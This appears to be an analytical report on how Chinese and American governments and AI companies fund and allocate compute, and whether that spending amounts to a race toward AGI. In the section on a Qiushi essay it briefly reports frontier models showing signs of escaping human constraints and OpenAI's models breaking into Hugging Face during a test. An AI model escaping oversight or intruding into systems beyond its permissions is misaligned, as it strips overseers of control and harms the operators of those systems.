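| Source of money | Size | What it mainly pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI "megaproject" under the 2017 plan | About $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Industry ministry's AGI projects | Data centres with 1,024 processors | Research |
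| National AI industry fund, 2025 | About 60 billion yuan | Stakes in AI companies |
| Third national chip fund | About $47 billion | Making chips in China |
| Bank of China programme, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | The whole AI industry, including data centres and robots |
| Provinces and cities | Varies | Local computing centres, subsidies and adoption |

The chip fund is about 150 times as large as the megaproject, which fits the plan's stronger language about chips. More Chinese chips would help any attempt to build AGI, but they would also go into phones, cars and weapons. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest it cares more about independence than speed.

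The Bank of China's programme comes to about $28 billion a year, or 4% of what the four largest American hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. It includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investments, so companies will have to pay much of it back. The money is for chips and computing centres, but also for robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that Chinese state banks prefer safe, mature technologies, which rules out most bets on AGI. But the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority and called large models a strategic pillar of national security.

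The national AI industry fund could invest in frontier developers, but its size doesn't show how much they will get. The third chip fund is one of its investors, so adding the two funds' sizes together counts some money twice.

Some public money reaches frontier companies. ChinaTalk notes that several state-led funds invested in March 2025 in Zhipu, whose founder wants to build AGI. It describes the sums as similar in scale to earlier investments in the company, which included $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. The state is therefore willing to support a company that is pursuing AGI, but AGI may not have been the reason for the investments, since Zhipu also sells models to businesses and public bodies.

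Local governments mostly pay for computing centres and adoption. Each province wants its own AI industry, which gives local governments reason to spread money around. Singer and Sheehan describe how the 2017 plan steered an existing network of government venture funds toward AI, including in inland areas that private investors avoided. Officials created an average of 238 such funds a year between 2013 and 2018. More recently, state-owned companies and local governments have led the rush to install DeepSeek's models, despite heavy debts and weak private investment.

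National targets tend to reappear in local plans. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, from July 2026, sets targets of an adoption rate above 90% by 2030 and core AI industries worth over 250 billion yuan. The National People's Congress encourages the government to buy or rent computing power to meet demand, and wants computing to be cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. Such a subsidy might help a start-up train a model, but it is just as useful to a factory that wants to use an existing model to inspect its products.

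### Whether the state has pooled its computing power

A government that wanted AGI quickly would probably give one or a few developers a very large number of chips in one place. No public evidence shows that Beijing has done this.

Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports an official total of 2,185 exaflops for China's AI computing power at the end of June 2026. If officials count operations on 16-bit numbers, that is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. Xinhua doesn't say how officials count, who owns the chips, or how much of the time the chips are in use. The total covers the whole country, including machines that public money didn't buy.

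Much of this equipment has been scattered. ChinaTalk reported in 2025 that China had added an estimated one million AI chips the year before, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. But companies and local governments had put them into many smaller centres, many of which stood partly idle. The chips belonged to different owners, so nobody could simply have moved them into one building. Their dispersal therefore doesn't fully support the sceptic's conclusion that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips. Still, the state influences many of those owners, and it didn't make them combine their chips.

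Beijing is now trying to use its data centres more efficiently by linking them. The five-year plan describes a national computing network that monitors spare capacity and matches it with users. This helps a company that needs a few hundred chips for a week. It is much less useful for training a frontier model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

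The plan also says that China will study the case for building "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters. These could serve a frontier developer, so the phrase may matter more than the one about exploring paths to general AI, but the plan leaves the decision to build them for later. The same section calls for the market to build and run computing facilities, and another part of the plan warns against building infrastructure too far ahead of need. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, wrote in August that AI Plus was, at its core, to be led by applications, and that computing power was still in short supply.

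### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that AI might develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

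The warning is a single sentence that follows mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that might escalate a conflict. The essay soon turns to poorer countries' lack of computing power. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. Still, the editors evidently meant to publish the sentence, because *Qiushi*'s website repeated it in a shorter article on 27 November.

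The essay also serves Chinese diplomacy. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The essay argues that no country can manage these risks alone, and it blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for excluding poorer nations from rule-making. Beijing wants Washington to lift its chip controls, so it has an interest in describing AI as a problem that requires cooperation, much as American companies have an interest in describing it as a race.

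If China's leaders do believe in an intelligence explosion, it is harder to argue that they are too indifferent to superintelligence to race for it. But the belief could lead a government either to race or to hold back. The first country to build superintelligence might also be the first to lose control of it, which should make winning less attractive. A government might equally decide that superintelligence would be safer in its own hands than in a rival's, as several heads of American AI companies have decided about their own companies.

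The essay recommends that governments keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment. It recommends neither racing nor stopping. A second article on the journal's website repeats the essay's advice to cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. An earlier commentary there, published in July after OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, agreed that loss of control was a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach. It also said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

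Other official statements in 2026 were calmer. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. The November essay may mean that some of them have become more worried, but it doesn't suggest that they have decided to try to reach superintelligence first.

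### What secrecy could hide

China's leaders publish little about their private discussions, so they could want AGI far more than their documents suggest. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", but the believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that he may have said this to avoid alarming Washington.

A secret project could also be large. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 5% of the official national total, if that total is measured at 16-bit precision. Officials could include such a cluster in the published figure without anyone noticing, or leave it out. Wuhan's supercomputing centre already does defence work, and the military may have other machines that don't appear in civilian plans. State banks and funds don't publish enough for outsiders to trace every loan to a particular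 data centre.

If Beijing had a secret AGI project, it would more likely involve a few companies and laboratories than the whole country. Beijing gets provinces, banks and companies to act by publishing slogans and targets, as it did with AI Plus, and officials compete to show that they are meeting the targets. It couldn't easily mobilise thousands of officials for a goal it never mentioned.

The Chinese state has become more protective of DeepSeek, the country's best AI company. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Provincial officials screened potential investors and told recruiters not to approach the company's staff, and Beijing advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. A government would take these steps to protect a secret AGI project, but it might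 also take them for any company that had just embarrassed its American competitors and whose engineers foreign rivals would pay a great deal to hire.

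## How American AI companies divide their money and computing power

The federal government spends so little on frontier AI that if anyone in the United States is funding AGI, companies are. The five companies with the most computing power for frontier AI at the end of 2025 were probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Filings, press reports and outside estimates show roughly how much these companies spend on developing models and how much on serving customers.

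### What the companies say they want

OpenAI is the most explicit about pursuing AGI. In its charter, it commits to trying to build AGI itself, though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so safely. It also writes there that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, which is a reason to spend heavily on research.

Google DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, but the company's stated mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, doesn't mention it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, reports shared AI research under a heading that covers the development of "our general AI models". Like the Chinese term for AGI, this phrase could refer to AGI or to general-purpose AI, but here it almost certainly means general-purpose models such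 as Gemini.

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, named for the company's goal, and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher". He was hiring researchers away from rivals at the time, so the promise was also a recruitment pitch.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. An American company must publish an S-1 before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it, so it deserves more weight than a speech. The filing gives the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, again without mentioning AGI. These companies generally write less about AGI in documents that bind them more, perhaps because nobody can define AGI well enough to promise it to shareholders.

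Anthropic's business plan is more revealing than its legal purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, in which case the filing probably understates its ambitions.

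A week later Anthropic amended the S-1 to add that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November it announced in another amendment that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

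METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on this. METR, an evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals would use this information to catch up.

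An AI that speeds up AI research need not be AGI, since it could write excellent code and still be poor at most other work. But self-improving AI is the most likely way for a short lead to become a long one. A company that tells investors its business depends on achieving this is describing something close to a race, even if it doesn't use the word AGI. Its statement can also be read commercially, because whoever develops models fastest will have the best products to sell.

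Anthropic's founders could also keep pursuing the goal against shareholders' wishes. After the share sale, they will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to cut its research if sales disappointed. Investor pressure may affect Anthropic less than it would most companies, though this doesn't show what the founders would do.

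### Anthropic's accounts

The gap between Anthropic's spending and revenue nearly closed in 2026. In 2025 the company spent about $9.7 billion and took in about $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Those figures could have suggested that it put research far ahead of sales. The table combines figures from the amended S-1, as given in Sacra's investor-research profile *Anthropic*, with operating results reported by Rijo. The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

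| Billions of dollars, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating expenses | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Over the nine months, Anthropic lost $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, so its customers' payments covered nearly all of its costs, including research. The third-quarter loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

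Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but it is a poor measure of the company's spending. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Convertible notes are debts that can turn into shares, so they become a larger liability on paper when the company becomes more valuable. The company records that increase as a loss without paying out any money.

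The compute line covers both research and inference, which means running models for customers. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, a split of about 60% to 40%. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that each dollar of revenue cost 60 cents to earn. If research still took 60% of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, research compute cost $5.9 billion in those three months, more than in all of 2025. If its share had fallen to 40%, it cost $3.9 billion.

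About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came through short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, so the company was paying extra to get computing power sooner. A company would do that whether it was racing or had customers waiting, which is why it matters who gets the chips when there aren't enough.

According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models and won't cut into it, even when this makes customers harder to serve. That fits the view that American companies put research first, but a company that cared only about sales would also protect its research, since customers, according to Rao, switch to the best model as soon as it comes out.

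In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers report how they allocate compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. It expected its own numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down together. If that is right, some of what Anthropic does, including how it uses its chips, depends on its rivals as well as its customers.

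### What Anthropic has promised to buy

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Customers have committed much less money to Anthropic than it has committed to compute. It had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's compute commitments are a bet on enormous growth, but a company with no interest in AGI might have made the same bet, because nine-month revenue had just grown thirteenfold in a year.

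Anthropic hasn't rushed to spend its investors' money either. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A company that wanted AGI at any cost might spend faster, but there may not have been enough chips to buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even with record spending, companies couldn't buy enough compute to meet demand.

### OpenAI's changing split

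Until 2025, OpenAI spent much more on research and training than on serving users. According to Epoch AI, press reports put its 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year spread, which raises the research figure to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion.

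| | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, so it spent more on research compute alone than it earned. Most of that research compute went on experiments and other development work rather than on the final training runs of models it released. The largest of those models was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At the top of every range, the run would have cost:

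100,000 chips × 165 days × 24 hours × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

That is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Using the low end of every range gives about $130 million. People who judge the pursuit of AGI by the cost of famous training runs therefore miss most of the research spending.

In 2025 OpenAI's compute spending rose by about $9.5 billion, to $16.3 billion, and the balance shifted from research toward inference, which means running models for users. About a third of the increase went to research and the rest to inference. Research spending still grew by about 60%, but inference spending more than quadrupled. This roughly fits the view that spending follows customers, at least for the additional money. It would also fit a company that had already given research as much as its researchers could use well.

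Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half goes to research again, that will be about $25 billion, or six times the federal government's estimated AI research funding for 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling.

### Companies that rent chips to their rivals

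The other three developers belong to larger companies with many uses for their chips. Alphabet says about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and it plans to give Cloud slightly more than half in 2026. That share includes Gemini for business customers and chips that other companies rent. The rest runs Google's own products, such as search and advertising, and supports DeepMind's research. Epoch's median estimate is that DeepMind used about 46% of Google's working chips, but the true share could be from a third to two-thirds.

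Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in shared costs in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Most of these costs are for AI research, but they also include philanthropy and some legal and staffing costs. The 2025 total is a little less than the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, about $8 billion of which was for compute.

Meta uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Commentators in mid-2025 thought these recommendation systems used 50–60% of its chips. The systems bring in money directly, so Meta has a strong reason to give them any spare capacity. Its superintelligence laboratory had far fewer paying customers in 2025 than OpenAI or Anthropic, so sales are a weaker explanation for its share of the chips. Better models might still have paid for themselves through Meta's apps.

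Some of these companies also supply their competitors. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 had computing power equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chips, about a fifth of SpaceX's total for AI. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month, starting in October.

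A company that valued being first to AGI above everything else would not rent a large data centre to a developer with better models. Google has another reason to rent to Anthropic, because it owns part of the company and would profit from its success. SpaceX may plan to spend the rent on more chips, and Epoch expects Colossus 2 to keep growing. Even so, both companies were willing to risk falling behind in exchange for Anthropic's money.

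### How much of the world's AI compute goes to frontier research

Capital expenditure is a poor guide to the share spent on frontier research. Axios expected the hyperscalers to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, including some spending on leases, power contracts and maintenance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that total AI capital expenditure, including that of other companies, was approaching $1 trillion a year.

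It is tempting to divide OpenAI's $50 billion by one of these totals. But OpenAI mostly rents its chips, and a year's rent pays for only part of what a chip cost its owner. Counting chips avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
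- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million

They add up to about 6.1 million. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but new chips take time to install. If that took three months, about 16 million were in operation. The five developers therefore used:

6.1 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 38% of the world's AI compute

If each of them divided its chips as OpenAI divided its spending in 2025, half of this went to research:

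38% × 0.5 ≈ 19%

Frontier research at the five companies therefore used about a fifth of the world's AI compute. The table shows how this share changes under other assumptions. If chips took about six months to install, only 12 million H100-equivalents would have been operating. The 20 million row applies if every chip was running as soon as its maker sold it.

| In operation worldwide | Used by the five developers | Frontier research, if half is research | Frontier research, if 70% is research |
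| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 million | 51% | 26% | 36% |
| 16 million | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| 20 million | 31% | 15% | 21% |

The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's split applies to everyone. OpenAI had far more users than most of its rivals, so it probably needed an unusually large share of its chips for inference. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025, and two Chinese developers with public accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent an even larger share. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's total compute, which would be most of what Epoch thinks DeepMind had. If research took 50% of OpenAI's chips, 60% of Anthropic's and 70% of everyone else's, and 16 million chips were in operation, frontier research would have used about 24% of the world's AI compute.

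The chip estimates are also rough. Together, the five companies had 4.3 million H100-equivalents if all were at the low end of Epoch's ranges, and 8.8 million if all were at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely because Epoch's errors for different companies should partly cancel out. OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed how much electrical power its computers use. Anthropic's figure depends largely on an estimate OpenAI gave in a memo to investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival's capacity look small.

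The inputs also come from separate Epoch studies that aren't fully consistent with each other, and Epoch describes one of them as more tentative than its usual work. Slower installation would mean that Google and Meta had fewer working chips too, so the top row of the table is somewhat too high. Epoch also counts chips by their rated speed, whether or not anyone is using them. Besides the five companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese developers also do some frontier research.

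Under any of these corrections, frontier research was still not the main use of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The other chips went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, robotics, biology, and the five developers' own customers. Citing the hyperscalers' $700 billion as the cost of a race to AGI therefore probably includes at least three dollars of other spending for every dollar of frontier research.

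OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power is probably growing. Epoch expected their computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, against about threefold for the world. It calculates that at those rates, two companies that together had 20% of the world's computing power would have 40% within two and a half years. But much of their new capacity may go to serving customers, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, so the computing power they use for research could grow more slowly than their total.

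### What the research spending says about AGI

Spending aimed at AGI is harder to estimate than spending on frontier research, because the same research also improves products. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent more on research than their current sales could support, which is the kind of evidence the allocation test relies on. But Anthropic's research paid off quickly. The company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, then earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An investor who thought AGI was nonsense would have been glad to fund that research. Nobody could have been sure of such large sales in advance, and many start-ups with similar hopes have failed, but it was clearly reasonable to hope for them.

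The figures therefore fit two descriptions of OpenAI and Anthropic. They may be companies pursuing AGI that found a very profitable way to pay for it, or software companies that invest heavily in their next product. Their statements make the first more likely. In 2018, OpenAI committed itself to building AGI, more than four years before ChatGPT gave it a large business. It is much more likely that the company found customers while pursuing that goal than that it invented the goal to sell a future product.

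The case is weaker for Google and Meta. Both have large businesses that better AI could help or threaten, and Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a danger to the company's search business in 2023. Both companies would probably have spent heavily on frontier models even if nobody at either had wanted AGI.

### Whether serving customers is part of the goal

Someone who thinks the companies are racing might object that these estimates count too little as part of the pursuit of AGI. Revenue from customers pays for the next model, so the chips that serve those customers may also be part of that pursuit.

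Until recently, customers paid for less than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research compute. After paying for inference compute, OpenAI had about $1.9 billion of revenue left in 2024, enough to cover 38% of its research compute. Anthropic had $1.8 billion left in 2025, enough to cover 44%. Investors had to supply the rest, and these figures exclude staff costs. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total compute costs, including research, by about $7 billion. The objection that customers now pay for the next model is therefore right, at least for Anthropic.

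But this doesn't make inference spending part of the cost of AGI, because a company would spend most of that money anyway. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on running models for customers who pay it $10 billion. It would do that even if it had no interest in AGI. If it then spends the $4 billion profit on research toward AGI, pursuing AGI has cost it $4 billion, not $10 billion, because the other $6 billion was an ordinary expense of a profitable business.

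The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic might never have sold chatbots if they hadn't wanted to build AGI, but customers would still have wanted the service, and another company would have bought chips to provide it. The founders' desire for AGI therefore explains why these companies exist better than it explains why the world has so many data centres.

AI companies also use inference for their own work. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that, in the same interview, Rao listed three uses for Anthropic's chips: developing models, speeding up the company's own work and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. But researchers are clearly using finished models to build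 new ones.

If a fifth of the five developers' inference compute had served their own researchers at the end of 2025, frontier research would have used 23% of the world's AI compute instead of 19%. The actual share of inference serving researchers was probably less than a fifth then and has probably grown since. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and record internal and external inference separately. If Anthropic succeeds in automating AI research with its own models, much of that research will consist of running finished models, so separating internal from external inference will matter more than separating research from inference.

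## What Chinese AI companies aim at and spend

The Chinese government seldom mentions AGI, but several of the Chinese companies that might build it do. By late 2026 one of the most explicit was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which admits to being years behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese company can therefore want AGI without expecting to reach it first.

### What the companies say they want

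Chan writes in a Brookings article on China's several AI races that Chinese developers talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, with Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions.

In a 2025 speech, Alibaba's Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu) made superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and in November 2025 Wu thought even that looked a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. A year later he sounded more cautious, saying that governments were changing their policies on computing power and that Alibaba might have to lower its long-term targets for both computing power and investment, as 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba's plans evidently depend on government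 policy as well as belief in superintelligence, though Wu's caution doesn't suggest that he has stopped believing in it.

ByteDance has become more open about its goal. On 3 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager in its AI research division, Seed, said that ByteDance had resolutely chosen to join the AGI wave and pursue the upper limit of intelligence. This was the first time anyone in Seed's management had publicly set out its approach, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026). Zhu was speaking at a scholarship event, where a company has a strong incentive to sound ambitious to young researchers.

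Some of ByteDance's choices support the speech. It doesn't invest in other developers of general-purpose models, because it wants to concentrate its resources on its own models, but Alibaba and Tencent both bought stakes in Zhipu. In 2025 Seed set up a unit for long-term research and exempted it from performance reviews.

But ByteDance doesn't expect to lead soon. Zhu said the company was not at the very front, according to 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told AI staff at an internal meeting that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest (第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026)). Because the meeting was internal, his estimate is probably more honest than one given in a public speech.

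Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, talks mostly about products. In November 2026 it published an article describing AI as a matter of survival, because companies that failed to embrace it would be overturned. That belief would give a company reason to spend heavily even if it had no interest in AGI. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that its new infrastructure was mainly for launching "AI-native" businesses, as 郑 (2026) reports in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*. Baidu, the search company behind the Ernie chatbot, also sells applications, and its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is expanding in cities around the world.

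The start-ups are harder to classify. Zhipu (Z.ai) combines its founder's hopes for AGI with an ordinary business, and MiniMax sells mostly to consumers. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model and has been cutting prices to win customers. Z.ai and MiniMax have said they do not plan to become profitable for the foreseeable future, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Accepting losses is closer to a sacrifice for AGI than giving a speech about it, but many start-ups with ordinary products also expect to lose money for years.

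### Two small companies with large research shares

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compared their spending with Anthropic's. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures, which cover different parts of 2025.

| | Z.ai, January–June | MiniMax, January–September | Anthropic, full year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
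| Research compute | 59% | 45% | 42% |
| Inference compute | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| Staff | 23% | 15% | 30%, including other costs |
| Other costs | 15% | 27% | Included above |
| Total spending | $312 million | $314 million | $9.7 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | About $12 | About $6 | About $2 |

Z.ai put 95% of its compute spending into research, compared with 60% at Anthropic and 74% at OpenAI in 2024. That share suggests Z.ai gave research a higher priority than either American company did. But what a company can build depends more on the total, and Z.ai spent only $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, about 23 times as much.

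Even research's share of Z.ai's spending overstates the company's commitment to it, because a company with few customers spends little on inference whether or not it cares about AGI. Z.ai also installed models on some customers' own computers, so those customers supplied the computing power.

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) attributes the growth to a sharp shift toward cloud services, for which Z.ai has to provide the computing power.

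| Z.ai, millions of yuan | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| Cost of serving customers | 95 | 702 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Research spending per yuan of revenue | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Z.ai's spending on these two items rose by about 1.14 billion yuan, and 53% of the increase went to serving customers. That cost includes more than compute, so it isn't an exact measure of spending on inference. Still, Z.ai's spending shifted toward serving customers, as OpenAI's had in 2025.

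Z.ai still spent more than twice its revenue on research in the first half of the year, and it lost 2 billion yuan (Mo and Baptista, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). In September it began raising $5 billion from shares and convertible debt (凤凰网科技, *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降*, 2026). The $5 billion would cover almost eight years of research at the first-half rate. Z.ai presumably intends to spend it much faster, but investors might be funding cloud services as much as research.

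MiniMax had a much larger audience, with more than 212 million users in the first nine months of 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, it had no training clusters of its own, so it rented computing power for research. Z.ai's core training also seems to rely mainly on outside suppliers. A comparison of capital expenditure would therefore understate both companies' research, as it would OpenAI's.

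### What the large companies are building

China's largest technology companies greatly increased their capital expenditure in 2026. *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) reports that Tencent's reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The table compares the Chinese and American companies in dollars, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The full-year figures assume that Tencent spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and that Alibaba spends as much in the other half of the year as it did between April and September.

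| Company | What it has reported or may spend | Rough total for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion, under consideration | $70 billion |
| Tencent | 166 billion yuan, January–September | $37 billion |
| Alibaba | 118 billion yuan, April–September | $35 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Up to $725 billion, expected | $725 billion |

The three Chinese companies' total is about $142 billion, a fifth of the American total. Half of it is the $70 billion that ByteDance is considering spending, a figure that comes from unnamed people who described discussions inside the company rather than from an announcement. 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026), which also gives the American total, reports that $70 billion would be more than double what ByteDance spent in 2025. If ByteDance spends only half of the $70 billion, the three companies will spend about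 15% of the American total.

Higher spending doesn't necessarily bring a proportional increase in computing power. Alibaba attributes part of its spending increase to more expensive chip components, and Tencent's capital expenditure also includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

The companies mostly justify the spending by pointing to customers. Alibaba says it is investing to meet "strong and accelerating customer demand", as translated from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Wu expects to recover the cost of AI computing power within three years, and has set a 2030 target of over $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers. Tencent has paid in advance for large amounts of computing power to improve its Hy models, supply its cloud customers, and run WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work.

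But "customer demand" includes demand from other companies that may be pursuing AGI. Alibaba says that AI laboratories' training and inference contributed to the growth of its cloud business, along with demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. When a laboratory rents chips from Alibaba to train a model, Alibaba is meeting customer demand, even if the laboratory is trying to build AGI. Customer demand and the pursuit of AGI therefore overlap as explanations of the spending in China, as they do when Anthropic rents chips from Google.

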